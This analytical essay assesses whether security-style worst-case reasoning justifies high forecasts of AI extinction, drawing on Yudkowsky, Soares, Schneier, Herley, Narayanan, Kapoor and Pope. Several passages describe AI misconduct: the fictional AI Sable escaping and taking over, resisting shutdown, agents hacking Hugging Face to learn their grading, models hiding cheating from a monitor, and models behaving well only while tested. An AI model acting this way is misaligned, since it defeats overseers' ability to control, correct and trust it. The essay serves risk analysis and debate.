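In a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares said people often mishear him as warning of a tiny risk that deserves a lot of attention. He thinks that building superhuman AI anytime soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence". MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem*, which Soares reviewed, calls extinction the "expected outcome" and gives the research leadership's probability as "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

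*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The person shouting means it as a prediction but isn't certain, because a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

The prediction applies only if someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of that happening, and a 95 per cent chance of extinction if it does. The reader's overall figure is then 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 per cent. Soares puts most of his hope in people deciding not to build it, which would leave his forecast untested.

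Yudkowsky and Soares also separate "easy calls" from "hard calls". It is an easy call that your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, and a hard call which numbers will come up. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what they decline to predict: when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new kind of AI, and what steps it would take to defeat people. Soares told Clearer Thinking that he can predict that Magnus Carlsen would beat a six-year-old at chess, but not what the board would look like just before the win. He thinks an AI might rapidly improve itself, but says this is "not central at all" to his argument.

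These examples are easy calls because lotteries have published odds and Carlsen has played thousands of games. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to base their confidence on an argument about how such an AI would work.

The book does tell a detailed story, about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulations. Kraus finds this setting unrealistic today, and even less plausible once AI has reached Sable's level. This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because the route is hard to predict. But the less they predict about the route, the fewer events before the final outcome could prove them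 wrong, which is part of what Barnett and his colleagues meant by calling such stories unfalsifiable.

### Powers within physical limits

The AI in this forecast is limited by physics. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's story as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They consider the particular inventions speculative, including machines that dismantle stars for fuel, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would push technology close to the limits of physics. This rules out the AI that the Omni Test supposes, which could choose any outcome directly.

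Their argument depends more on the least such an AI could do. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. The supplement explains the figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If it took 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one firing, the computer would still get through a million a second:

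(10⁹ / 1,000) / 100 = 10,000

At that speed an AI would do about 190 years of thinking in a week. The calculation shows what hardware permits, and its authors say it isn't an estimate of what fully simulating a neuron would take.

Research involves more than thinking, so an AI that thinks faster won't speed it up by the same factor. MIRI concedes that a car 100 times as fast wouldn't let you do your shopping 100 times as fast, because you would still have to walk around the shop. Suppose a project takes people ten years, and they spend 1 per cent of that time waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten. An AI thinking 10,000 times as fast would finish the rest in about nine hours and the whole project in about 37 days. If the waiting were 20 per cent, the project would take about two years. At these speeds, how much waiting an AI could avoid matters far more than whether it thinks 10,000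 or a million times as fast as a person.

MIRI expects a powerful AI to avoid most of the delay from slow physical experiments. The designers of space probes can't test cheaply in space, so they plan carefully and run simulations, and an AI that thinks fast would treat every experiment that way. It would also favour very small machines, which can run experiments faster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that such machines are possible because living things already contain them. Algae, for example, are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day.

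Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated that all the books ever written would fit in a speck 1/200 of an inch wide. He reasoned from the size of atoms, and he knew that DNA stores information even more densely. Engineers have since got much closer to his figure, but a two-terabyte memory card, which is larger than his speck, holds only about 1/57 as much. Feynman was right about what physics allows, but his calculation didn't show how long it would take to get there. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that something can be physically possible without engineers being able to do it.

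*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI would need many rounds of experiments to build nanomachines. Chip designers can trust their plans because they use parts that other people have studied exhaustively, and nobody has such parts for nanomachines. Physicists know the relevant laws, but according to the essay, simulating a whole machine from them is impossible in practice. If the essay is right, people would have more time to notice the AI's experiments.

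A cryptographer who overestimates an attacker wastes some effort, but the proof still covers every weaker attacker. Yudkowsky and Soares are making a forecast, so if they overestimate the AI, their conclusion may be false.

### How a search makes rare harms likely

An AI might find the few actions that lead to disaster even though it has many others to choose from. In MIRI's dialogue about passwords, Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Of about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, 10¹⁰⁰ make the program misbehave. A computer that tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might find one. Coral adds that the difference comes from something selecting for unusual results, whether or not it is hostile.

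This is adversarial selection, in which a search process picks out harmful options because they serve its goal. Smaller numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose one possible action in 100,000 is disastrous. The chance that 1,000 random actions include at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Now suppose an AI compares a million possible actions before taking one, and disastrous actions serve its goal best. The chance that there is at least one among the million is

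1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

so the first action it takes is almost certain to be a disaster. The worst case is then also the expected case. When Shlegeris gave "something is working against you" as a reason to assume the worst, he had this sort of process in mind.

The result needs two premises. The first is that the AI searches for harmful options, either for their own sake or because they serve its goal. If its ranking were unrelated to harm, its top-ranked action would be disastrous one time in 100,000, however many actions it compared.

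The second is that the AI can recognise disastrous actions. Suppose it spots every one but also mistakes one ordinary action in 1,000 for a disastrous one. Among a million actions, it would then pick out about 10 disastrous ones and 1,000 ordinary ones. If it chose among these at random, its chance of causing a disaster would be about 1 per cent. That is 1,000 times the rate for a random action, but still far from certain.

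Both calculations also assume that disastrous options exist. Coral grants that if a program has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter how clever the attacker is.

Yudkowsky and Soares base the first premise on what would help an AI achieve its goal, not on malice. A chess program takes its opponent's pieces because this helps it win. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would likewise take resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both would help with almost any goal. An AI whose goal left out human welfare would therefore rank some disastrous plans highly, even if it wasn't aiming for disaster.

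People who predict that a powerful AI will be an adversary expect its goal to leave out what its developers want, because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and gave them a taste for sugar and an interest in sex. These worked well until people invented junk food and birth control. Soares told Clearer Thinking that someone watching early humans could not have told whether they cared about reproduction itself, because they would have had children either way. He thinks observers likewise can't tell whether a helpful chatbot cares about helping. Kraus replies that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the AI and change it.

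If safe and dangerous AIs are equally likely to behave helpfully, helpful behaviour is evidence of neither safety nor danger, so a forecast of disaster above 90 per cent has to rest on something else. Soares appeals to the example of evolution, theoretical arguments about training, and cases in which chatbots do things their developers tried to prevent. He also says that the burden of proof is on people who want to build smarter machines. That may be a good reason to stop them, but it concerns what to do under uncertainty and can't raise the probability of disaster.

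The second premise is about ability. Companies want AIs that can do original science and carry out long plans, and such an AI could probably also tell which plans would give it more power. It would still have to carry out those plans, and Kraus suggests that this would be harder if other AI models read its messages and memory and if laboratories made dangerous materials harder to get.

MIRI answers that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and "only one of them needs to work". If ten independent attacks each had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. But the attacks might not be independent. One good monitor could expose all ten, just as one bug could expose all seven of the keys in Coral's example. The first failed attack might also lead people to shut the AI down.

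### From insecure software to a low chance of success

In 2017 Yudkowsky used security practice to argue that some projects have almost no chance of success. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his sequel to the password dialogue, is about a company that has raised $100 million to build "merchant drones" that would fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods. Mr Topaz, who heads the project, plans to think about security after he has a working prototype. When Amber, an investor, worries that people might trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give it to just anyone.

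Amber asks Coral to advise Topaz, since raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent would be very valuable. Coral replies that good advice multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement brings them to 200,000 to 1. His chance of success rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 per cent, or, as Coral puts it, from "0.0% to 0.0%". The same improvement in odds would raise a 15 per cent chance to about 47 per cent. This relationship forms an S-shaped curve, which Shlegeris later used to decide where safety work does the most good.

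Coral's reasons for putting Topaz so far down the curve, which run through both dialogues, amount to the following argument:

1. People without the security mindset always fail to secure a complex system, and people with it sometimes fail.
2. Few people have it, and those who lack it can't tell who does, so they hire the wrong experts or overrule the right ones.
3. Security takes longer (Coral's optimistic minimum is two more years or 50 per cent more time, whichever is less), so careless competitors finish first.
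4. The same is true of any new and complex system that has to withstand a powerful search for its weak points.
5. Such a project will therefore almost certainly fail unless someone with the security mindset helps to lead it from the start.

Yudkowsky has advanced AI in mind. The argument is valid if "always" in the first step means always, but Coral's evidence for that step is thin. She points to internet-connected light bulbs that hackers have taken over, and to websites that accept "Password1!" but reject a much stronger password made of four ordinary words. These examples show that bad security is common and that successful companies tolerate it, but not how often projects without the right leader fail. Coral also gives no data to support odds of a million to one.

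To support those odds, a researcher would have to list projects before knowing how they turned out and judge each leader's security mindset at the start. Otherwise, the researcher might take every break-in as proof that the leader lacked that mindset. The researcher would also need to know which systems skilled attackers had tried to break, and count first releases separately from later, repaired versions, since Soares says that with superintelligence "you don't get retries".

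Even if every comparable project had failed, that record would support a weaker claim than Coral's. When all of n projects fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n. Three hundred failures would therefore suggest a success rate below 1 per cent, and it would take about three million to suggest a rate below one in a million. Someone would also have to show that AI projects resemble the software projects on the list.

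Security professionals have long experience to draw on. *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures Relevant to AGI Alignment* is based on a career spent attacking and defending computer systems since 2000. Its first lesson is that "security doesn't happen by accident". That experience is good evidence about how systems fail, but estimating how often they fail also requires counting the systems that didn't.

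Some sceptics object that people notice security failures and overlook successes. News outlets report a stolen database, but not a payroll system that keeps working. Experts also have a reason to warn of everything, because people remember the warnings that come true and forget the rest. This is a good objection to estimating a failure rate from famous cases. But the bias can also run the other way, because a system with no reported break-ins may never have been attacked, or may contain intruders nobody has found.

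A reader who had worked in fraud prevention raised a related doubt in a comment on the logistic-curve dialogue. Thieves already have most people's credit card details, yet banks survive and treat fraud as a modest yearly cost. The reader concluded that a standard suited to designing one piece of software may be wrong for deciding how much a whole industry should spend. Coral partly agrees, since she accepts fixing bugs as they appear when a failure would destroy nothing important. But banks can refund a stolen payment, so their survival shows that people can live with many small failures and is weaker evidence about a failure that nobody could reverse.

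Another reader disputed the claim that organisations can't acquire the skill. A medical equipment company had made one of its developers head of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. This is only one anecdote, but the first two steps of Coral's argument imply that such cases should be very rare.

Near the end, Amber proposes to assume that Coral is wrong, because she can succeed only if he is. Coral calls it "sheer madness" to make such an assumption more than once, because several unlikely assumptions together describe a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He wants plans to start from what is probably true, and a prediction that AI will defeat its makers has to meet the same standard.

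### What the forecast has to establish

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that training will probably produce an AI whose goals favour disastrous plans, that it will be able to recognise and carry out those plans, and that nobody will stop it first. Kraus raises three similar questions in a review: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would win, and what people will do before anyone builds it. If disaster requires the bad answer to all three, it is 90 per cent likely only if those answers have an average probability of about 96.5 per cent, each given the ones before it (0.965³ ≈ 0.9). The individual probabilities could be that high if many routes lead to the same disaster, but someone has to argue for each probability. A designer who assumes such an AI in order to build a system that can withstand it doesn't need any of these probabilities.

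## The objection that a worst case is not an estimate

Critics suspect that people who forecast disaster often base their probabilities on the worst case. They think these forecasters adopt a security engineer's assumption that an attacker will find any weakness, and then come to expect the attack. Security researchers have made the same complaint about their own field, where they can compare the worst case with what attackers actually do.

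### Schneier's two essays

Writers on AI often explain the security mindset by quoting Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) remembers opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card for ordering the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

Schneier also describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. She then wondered who else could have collected it, and worked out how a thief might exploit this. He says readers can quibble with her analysis, and he himself wonders whether the dealer's insurance would cover the loss. But he values her noticing the weakness, and makes no claim about how many thieves would try it.

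Two years later, Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, complained about a conference panel whose members had taken turns describing their nightmare scenarios. His own nightmare was "that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios". By worst-case thinking he means imagining the worst possible outcome and then "acting as if it were a certainty", and he makes four charges against it:

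1. It counts only half of the costs and benefits, because it looks at what could go wrong and ignores how likely that is and what a precaution would cost.
2. It begs the question, by requiring anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare is impossible.
3. It can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without one the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy.
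4. It rewards ignorance, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

Schneier can consistently hold both views, because finding a weakness is a separate task from deciding what to do about it. Suppose the dealership returns 10,000 cars a year, and a thief uses this trick to take a $30,000 car once a decade. The expected loss is $3,000 a year. If checking everyone's identity costs a dollar a car in staff time, the checks cost $10,000 a year, so the dealer could be right to leave the weakness unfixed even though the student correctly identified it.

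The charge about proof is harder to apply to AI than it looks, because Schneier also thinks that anyone who wants to depart from the status quo should have to make the case for it. Building a superintelligence would be a very large change, so Soares's view that the burden of proof lies with the builders fits Schneier's rule fairly well. But Schneier would let the builders meet that burden with a good case about costs and benefits, without demanding proof that disaster is impossible.

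### Claims that no observation can refute

Barnett and his colleagues call stories of AI doom unfalsifiable. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives a precise version of that complaint about computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He starts from the observation that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no number of years without one shows it is secure, because an attack may still come.

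Consider the claim that a password needs at least 12 characters to be secure. To refute it, someone would have to produce a shorter password that is secure. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't refute the claim, since a thief might still guess it. In symbols, let Y be the set of passwords that will stay safe and X the set of passwords with at least 12 characters. The two claims that people tend to confuse are:

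- 12 characters are necessary: everything in Y is also in X
- 12 characters are sufficient: everything in X is also in Y

A single break-in through a long password refutes the claim that long passwords are secure. To refute the claim that a password must be long to be secure, someone would have to find a short password that is secure, and nobody can ever observe that a password is secure.

Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a precaution but no observation can justify dropping one. In slides called *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley asks why it is so hard to answer a simple question like whether websites should hide a password as the user types it. In 2009 Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop hiding passwords, but after a week of furious argument online, he wrote that he had probably been wrong.

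Treating every precaution as necessary can also lead to impossible demands. Security experts tell people to choose random passwords and never to reuse them. Someone with 100 accounts and a 40-bit password for each would have to memorise about 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to learning 1,362 digits of pi.

One response is to call a system insecure if something bad *can* happen to it, whether or not it will. Herley thinks this makes the claim empty, since anything that a precaution doesn't make impossible can happen. He also points out that a popular textbook shifts from "can" to "will" when it warns that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". A better response is to state when a precaution should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference would count against it. Those conditions have to be chosen carefully, because passengers on ships with and without lifeboats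 have the same experience until a ship sinks.

Some claims about AI have the form that Herley criticises. The claim that no AI without a certain property is safe can't be refuted by pointing to a well-behaved AI that lacks the property, because that AI might misbehave later. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" also has no time limit, and Herley points out that a prediction without one can come true but can never be shown false.

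An unfalsifiable claim may still be correct. Herley says that the password rules he criticises may have value, but that if they have none, people will not find out. The same is true of a strong-adversary assumption. A successful attack will show designers that they underestimated what an attacker can do, but nothing will show them that they overestimated it. A forecaster who overestimates an attacker will then set the probability too high, and experience may never correct it.

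### Where the attacks go

If attackers exploited every weakness, most internet users would be in constant trouble. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a chapter of *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley ask why this doesn't happen. They cite a survey in which 90 per cent of people reused passwords across accounts, and a report that 80 per cent were running out-of-date versions of Flash, a browser plug-in that attackers often exploited. Yet estimates at the time suggested that attackers hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5 per cent of users a year.

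The usual threat model has one defender and one attacker, who keeps trying until something works. That can't describe everybody's situation, because there were two billion people online and nothing like two billion attackers. Florêncio and Herley instead model a crowd of attackers who want money and who each attack a large number of people at once. In simplified form, an attacker's expected profit is

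profit = N × p × (1 − s) × G − C

where N is the number of people attacked, p is the chance that the attack gets into an account, s is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud, G is what the attacker gains from a success, and C is the cost of the whole campaign.

An attacker who guesses that people use their dog's name as a password can lose money, even though many people do. Suppose finding out the name of someone's dog costs a dollar, and the attacker does this for a million people. If the name opens 5 per cent of their accounts, the attacker gets into 50,000. If the banks stop 99 per cent of the thefts, 500 succeed. At $1,000 each, they bring in $500,000, which is $500,000 less than the attacker spent. The attack would be very profitable if the attacker knew in advance which 500 people to choose.

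Herley develops this last point in a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a thief needs one attack in 20 to pay, the thief must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Such signs are rare. Most people escape because attackers don't pick them, even though their defences would fail against an attack.

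This is the best evidence in the security literature that worst cases make poor estimates, but it applies only to thieves, because Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who want something other than money and those who care about one particular target. Their result also depends on what attacks cost. In the example above, an AI that could find each dog's name for ten cents would turn the loss of $500,000 into a profit of $400,000. Someone who expects an AI to exploit every weakness therefore has to explain why the limits on thieves won't apply to it. MIRI's picture of scientists working at 10,000 times human speed is partly an attempt to do that, but it addresses what the AI could do and not what it would want.

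### Capability, power and speculative risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that forecasts of AI catastrophe overlook people's ability to limit an AI's power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. People who fear superintelligence expect growing capability to bring growing power, and growing power to lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that people can stop it from turning into power by limiting what AI systems have access to, monitoring them and keeping humans in charge of important decisions.

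Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible. They ask how such a system would come to be in charge of anything. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An AI would have to do well in many small jobs before anyone gave it a big one.

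An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass these tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add further defences around the model. This research programme is reasonable, but it relies on methods that Carlsmith and ARC find difficult, so it doesn't yet show that the risk is low.

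Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by pursuing aims that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that research might tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where a forecast of 10 per cent mostly reflects events that haven't been decided yet, and more observation wouldn't help much.

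In this sense a speculative risk can still be large. An asteroid with a 90 per cent chance of hitting the Earth would be just as speculative as one with a 2 per cent chance. Calling a risk speculative is useful as a reason to look for better evidence, but not as a reason to expect that evidence to be reassuring. AI researchers may be unable to find out what a system would do with great power until it has some, whereas astronomers could measure YR4's path without waiting for it to arrive.

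Narayanan and Kapoor also mix prediction with advice. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". But a limit that should exist has no effect until someone puts it in place, so a recommended limit is no more an estimate of AI's power than a worst case is.

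Their position has shifted since then. In the 2025 guide they said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would not lead to superintelligence because the external limits would remain. In a July keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. In another 2026 note, he wrote that human control could break down if recursive self-improvement ran in a closed loop without people, and called this a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

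By September, Kapoor and Narayanan were also responding to real incidents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it counts against the view that AI systems will gain power only when people grant it.

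In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still object to treating superintelligence as "all powerful", and want alignment to be one defence among many. They also report that when frontier AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. But Narayanan now names a condition under which the framework might fail, which makes his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares easier to test.

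### From a missing proof to a likely catastrophe

The objection is easiest to assess with the steps written out. Suppose a company has put safeguards around a powerful AI, and the attacker is the AI itself. The faulty argument would go like this:

1. Nobody can show that the safeguards would hold against every attack.
2. Therefore some attack would defeat them.
3. Therefore they will fail.
4. Therefore catastrophe is likely.

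Each "therefore" depends on an unstated premise. Inferring a real weakness from a missing proof requires assuming that safeguards without a proof contain a flaw. For complicated software this is usually a reasonable assumption. But it isn't always true, since most ciphers in use also lack a full proof and some of them may be sound.

A flaw leads to failure only if an attacker looks for it, finds it and uses it before someone repairs it. Most of the weaknesses that Florêncio and Herley describe never led to a theft, because no attacker did all of this. Whether an AI would do so depends on its goals and how well it can search.

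Failure leads to catastrophe only if it does enormous damage and nobody contains it. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction matters here because an AI that escapes its safeguards may still lack the power to do much damage. A forecast about the world, not just this company, also has to include the chance that someone builds such an AI.

The probability of catastrophe from this AI through such a flaw is then a product:

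Pr[catastrophe] = Pr[flaw] × Pr[AI exploits it | flaw] × Pr[catastrophe | AI exploits it]

If the three probabilities are 95, 30 and 10 per cent, their product is about 3 per cent. If all three are 95 per cent, it is about 86 per cent. The same proof is missing in both cases, so its absence doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Whether anyone argues this way

MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* applies Schneier's essay to AI. It considers a proposal for a safe AI that would only answer questions in text, choosing whichever answer it predicted would achieve the questioner's goal. A commenter, Viliam Bur, suggested asking it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI might reply that the patient was certain to die soon, predicting that the patient would then commit suicide and so end the disease at no cost.

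This demonstrates a flaw in the proposal. MIRI doesn't estimate how often such an AI would give an answer like that, and the post ends by warning against unlimited scepticism, since "we must think with probabilities". The post stops at the second step of the faulty argument, which is reasonable for someone designing a system.

Yudkowsky's dialogue about passwords goes further, but gives a reason. His character Coral says it is much harder to keep a system out of strange states when something is selecting for them than when they happen "only by accident". Adversarial selection is an independent reason to expect failure, as long as there is separate evidence that the AI's goal would favour searching for those states.

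The sequel comes closest to making the faulty argument. Coral puts the odds against Mr Topaz's drones at a million to one, mainly because nobody with the security mindset is leading the project. That makes the mindset a necessary condition for security, and Herley showed that nobody can refute claims of that kind. If a project without it seemed to be doing well, Coral could say that attackers hadn't found the hole yet. Coral's few examples of bad security don't independently support such extreme odds.

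In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply the premises needed to turn the worst case into a prediction. They argue from evolution and from how training works that an AI would have the wrong goals, and from physics that it could defeat humanity. Critics can reject those arguments, but the objection that a worst case isn't an estimate doesn't answer them.

The wider case for expecting superintelligence soon doesn't depend on security reasoning either. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks it into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim needs its own evidence. All three could be true without the AI being hostile, so they can raise the probability of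 a powerful adversary only when combined with an argument about the AI's goals.

### When failure cannot be undone

Defenders of worst-case design can reply that a missing guarantee matters more when nobody can repair the damage. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he compared advanced AI to a space probe, and so did Soares when he said that "you don't get retries".

Herley's work gives this reply some support. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, he points out that banks can reverse most transactions, so a thief who has someone's password still has trouble keeping the money. His formula for the thief's profit therefore includes the chance that a bank steps in. Worst cases rarely hurt internet users partly because somebody else can undo them, but if an AI killed everyone, no one would be left to undo the harm.

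Herley also says the old threat model applies again in one case, because a defender "can neglect no defense if the asset is infinitely valuable". He is referring to what an attacker could gain, which he says is never infinite. People who worry about extinction would apply the same reasoning to what humanity could lose. Another version of the article calls defending against every attack "appropriate in high-assurance settings". In his paper on unfalsifiability, Herley accepts that a formal guarantee is vital for some properties.

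A failure rate that leads to only minor expense in a system that can be repaired could be intolerable in one whose failure is permanent. For example, if a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each year and each failure costs a million dollars to repair, its owners can expect to spend about $100,000 over a century. If a second system has the same failure rate but loses everything it protects when it fails, the chance of that loss within a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

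So the reply can justify demanding much stronger evidence of safety for AI than for a shopping website. The stakes change how much risk people should accept, but not the chance of failure, which was one in 1,000 for both systems. Irreversibility also makes that chance harder to learn. The website's owners can count its failures and correct a bad estimate, but the AI's owners have no failures to count until it is too late, so neither optimists nor pessimists about AI have a track record.

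Schneier would probably still object. His list of fears that lend themselves to worst-case thinking includes "annihilating the planet", along with terrorism and harm to children. He would also want to know what the precautions might destroy. If stopping AI research could also lead to an irreversible loss, such as a permanent concentration of power in whoever enforced the ban, then choosing between stopping and continuing requires some estimate of how likely each worst case is.

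## Whether AI systems act like attackers

Shannon's codebreaker and Dolev and Yao's saboteur are enemies by definition, so cryptographers who use either model can take an enemy for granted. AI developers have to find out whether the system they are building is an enemy. If training rarely produces an AI that works against people, cryptography is a misleading guide to most of their work.

### Pope's objection

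Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argued that computer security is a poor guide to machine learning. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, was responding to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity.

Part of his case is that neural networks keep working after changes that would break a secure system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network and lose little performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks, then add up the changes in the weights to get one model that is good at several of them. By contrast, password systems add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and adding the salt after hashing instead would make the salt nearly useless.

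These examples show that networks survive clumsy changes, but not that they would survive changes designed to do harm. Pope accepts that clever users could easily get ChatGPT to break its rules. He points out, though, that the users were the attackers, and that ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weak points.

His main argument compares two methods that each work 99 per cent of the time. If a security filter blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none. Even an attacker who just tried 300 independent attacks would probably get one through:

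1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Suppose a training method gives an AI good values 99 per cent of the time. Training doesn't involve an attacker who looks for a way round the method, so a developer who uses it once has a 1 per cent chance of failure. Pope calls such a method very close to a full solution.

How close depends on how often developers use the method and how much harm one failure could do. If they used it in 100 training runs with independent results, the chance of at least one misaligned AI would be about 63 per cent. Training would still not be hostile, but someone who thinks a single misaligned AI could be fatal would want a much better method.

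Pope also rejects perfect robustness as a standard. Enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations. He thinks giving an AI a similar wish to avoid corrupting inputs is easier than making it immune to all of them. He saw weak signs of this wish in ChatGPT and GPT-4, though his evidence was what they said when he asked them.

### Whether the system thinks back

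A commenter replied that the difference between computer security and ordinary software engineering is whether the system "is thinking back". Developers should therefore ask what would happen to any safety method if the AI thought about it. A method might work on today's chatbots only because they never think about it.

Pope had already granted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argued that an AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it. He and the commenter agreed that training doesn't try to trick anyone, but disagreed about how many ways of training an AI would produce an AI that does try. The commenter thought most would, and that developers therefore need a security engineer's habits even to choose the training data. Pope expected AIs that learn from human writing to be much more like people than Yudkowsky assumes.

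As Shlegeris pointed out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a misaligned AI would work against its developers but the training process doesn't, so it matters how common misaligned models are. A developer needs both ideas to interpret a safety test. Suppose 10 per cent of the models that a training process might produce are misaligned, and a test catches nine in ten of those while passing every good model. The share of misaligned models among those that pass is then

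(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

If the misaligned models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, the test catches none of them and the share of misaligned models stays at 10 per cent. To judge how much a pass lowers the risk, the developer therefore has to consider whether a model would try to defeat the test. But if only one model in a million were misaligned to begin with, the risk would be small even if the test caught none of them.

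Developers can change how common misalignment is. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data cut its misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the model's behaviour worse. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. This supports Pope's view that training data shapes an AI's values, although a score of 9 per cent would be far too high if one failure could be fatal.

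Training can nevertheless work against a developer much as an attacker would. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked coding agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. The training process involved no intent to deceive, but a developer who trains against a detector selects for whatever the detector misses, so Pope's 99 per cent can fall with use.

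### Barnett and colleagues on adversaries and evidence

In a 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, raise a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares take chatbots' strange behavior when given prompts designed to make them misbehave as a sign of how a smarter AI might behave in new surroundings. Barnett and his colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to face inputs chosen to make it misbehave.

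That claim is too strong for AI systems in use today, because people do attack them. In a prompt injection, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI will read. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, that the model resisted such attacks somewhat less well than its predecessor until the company added safeguards. In these cases, though, the AI is the target rather than the attacker.

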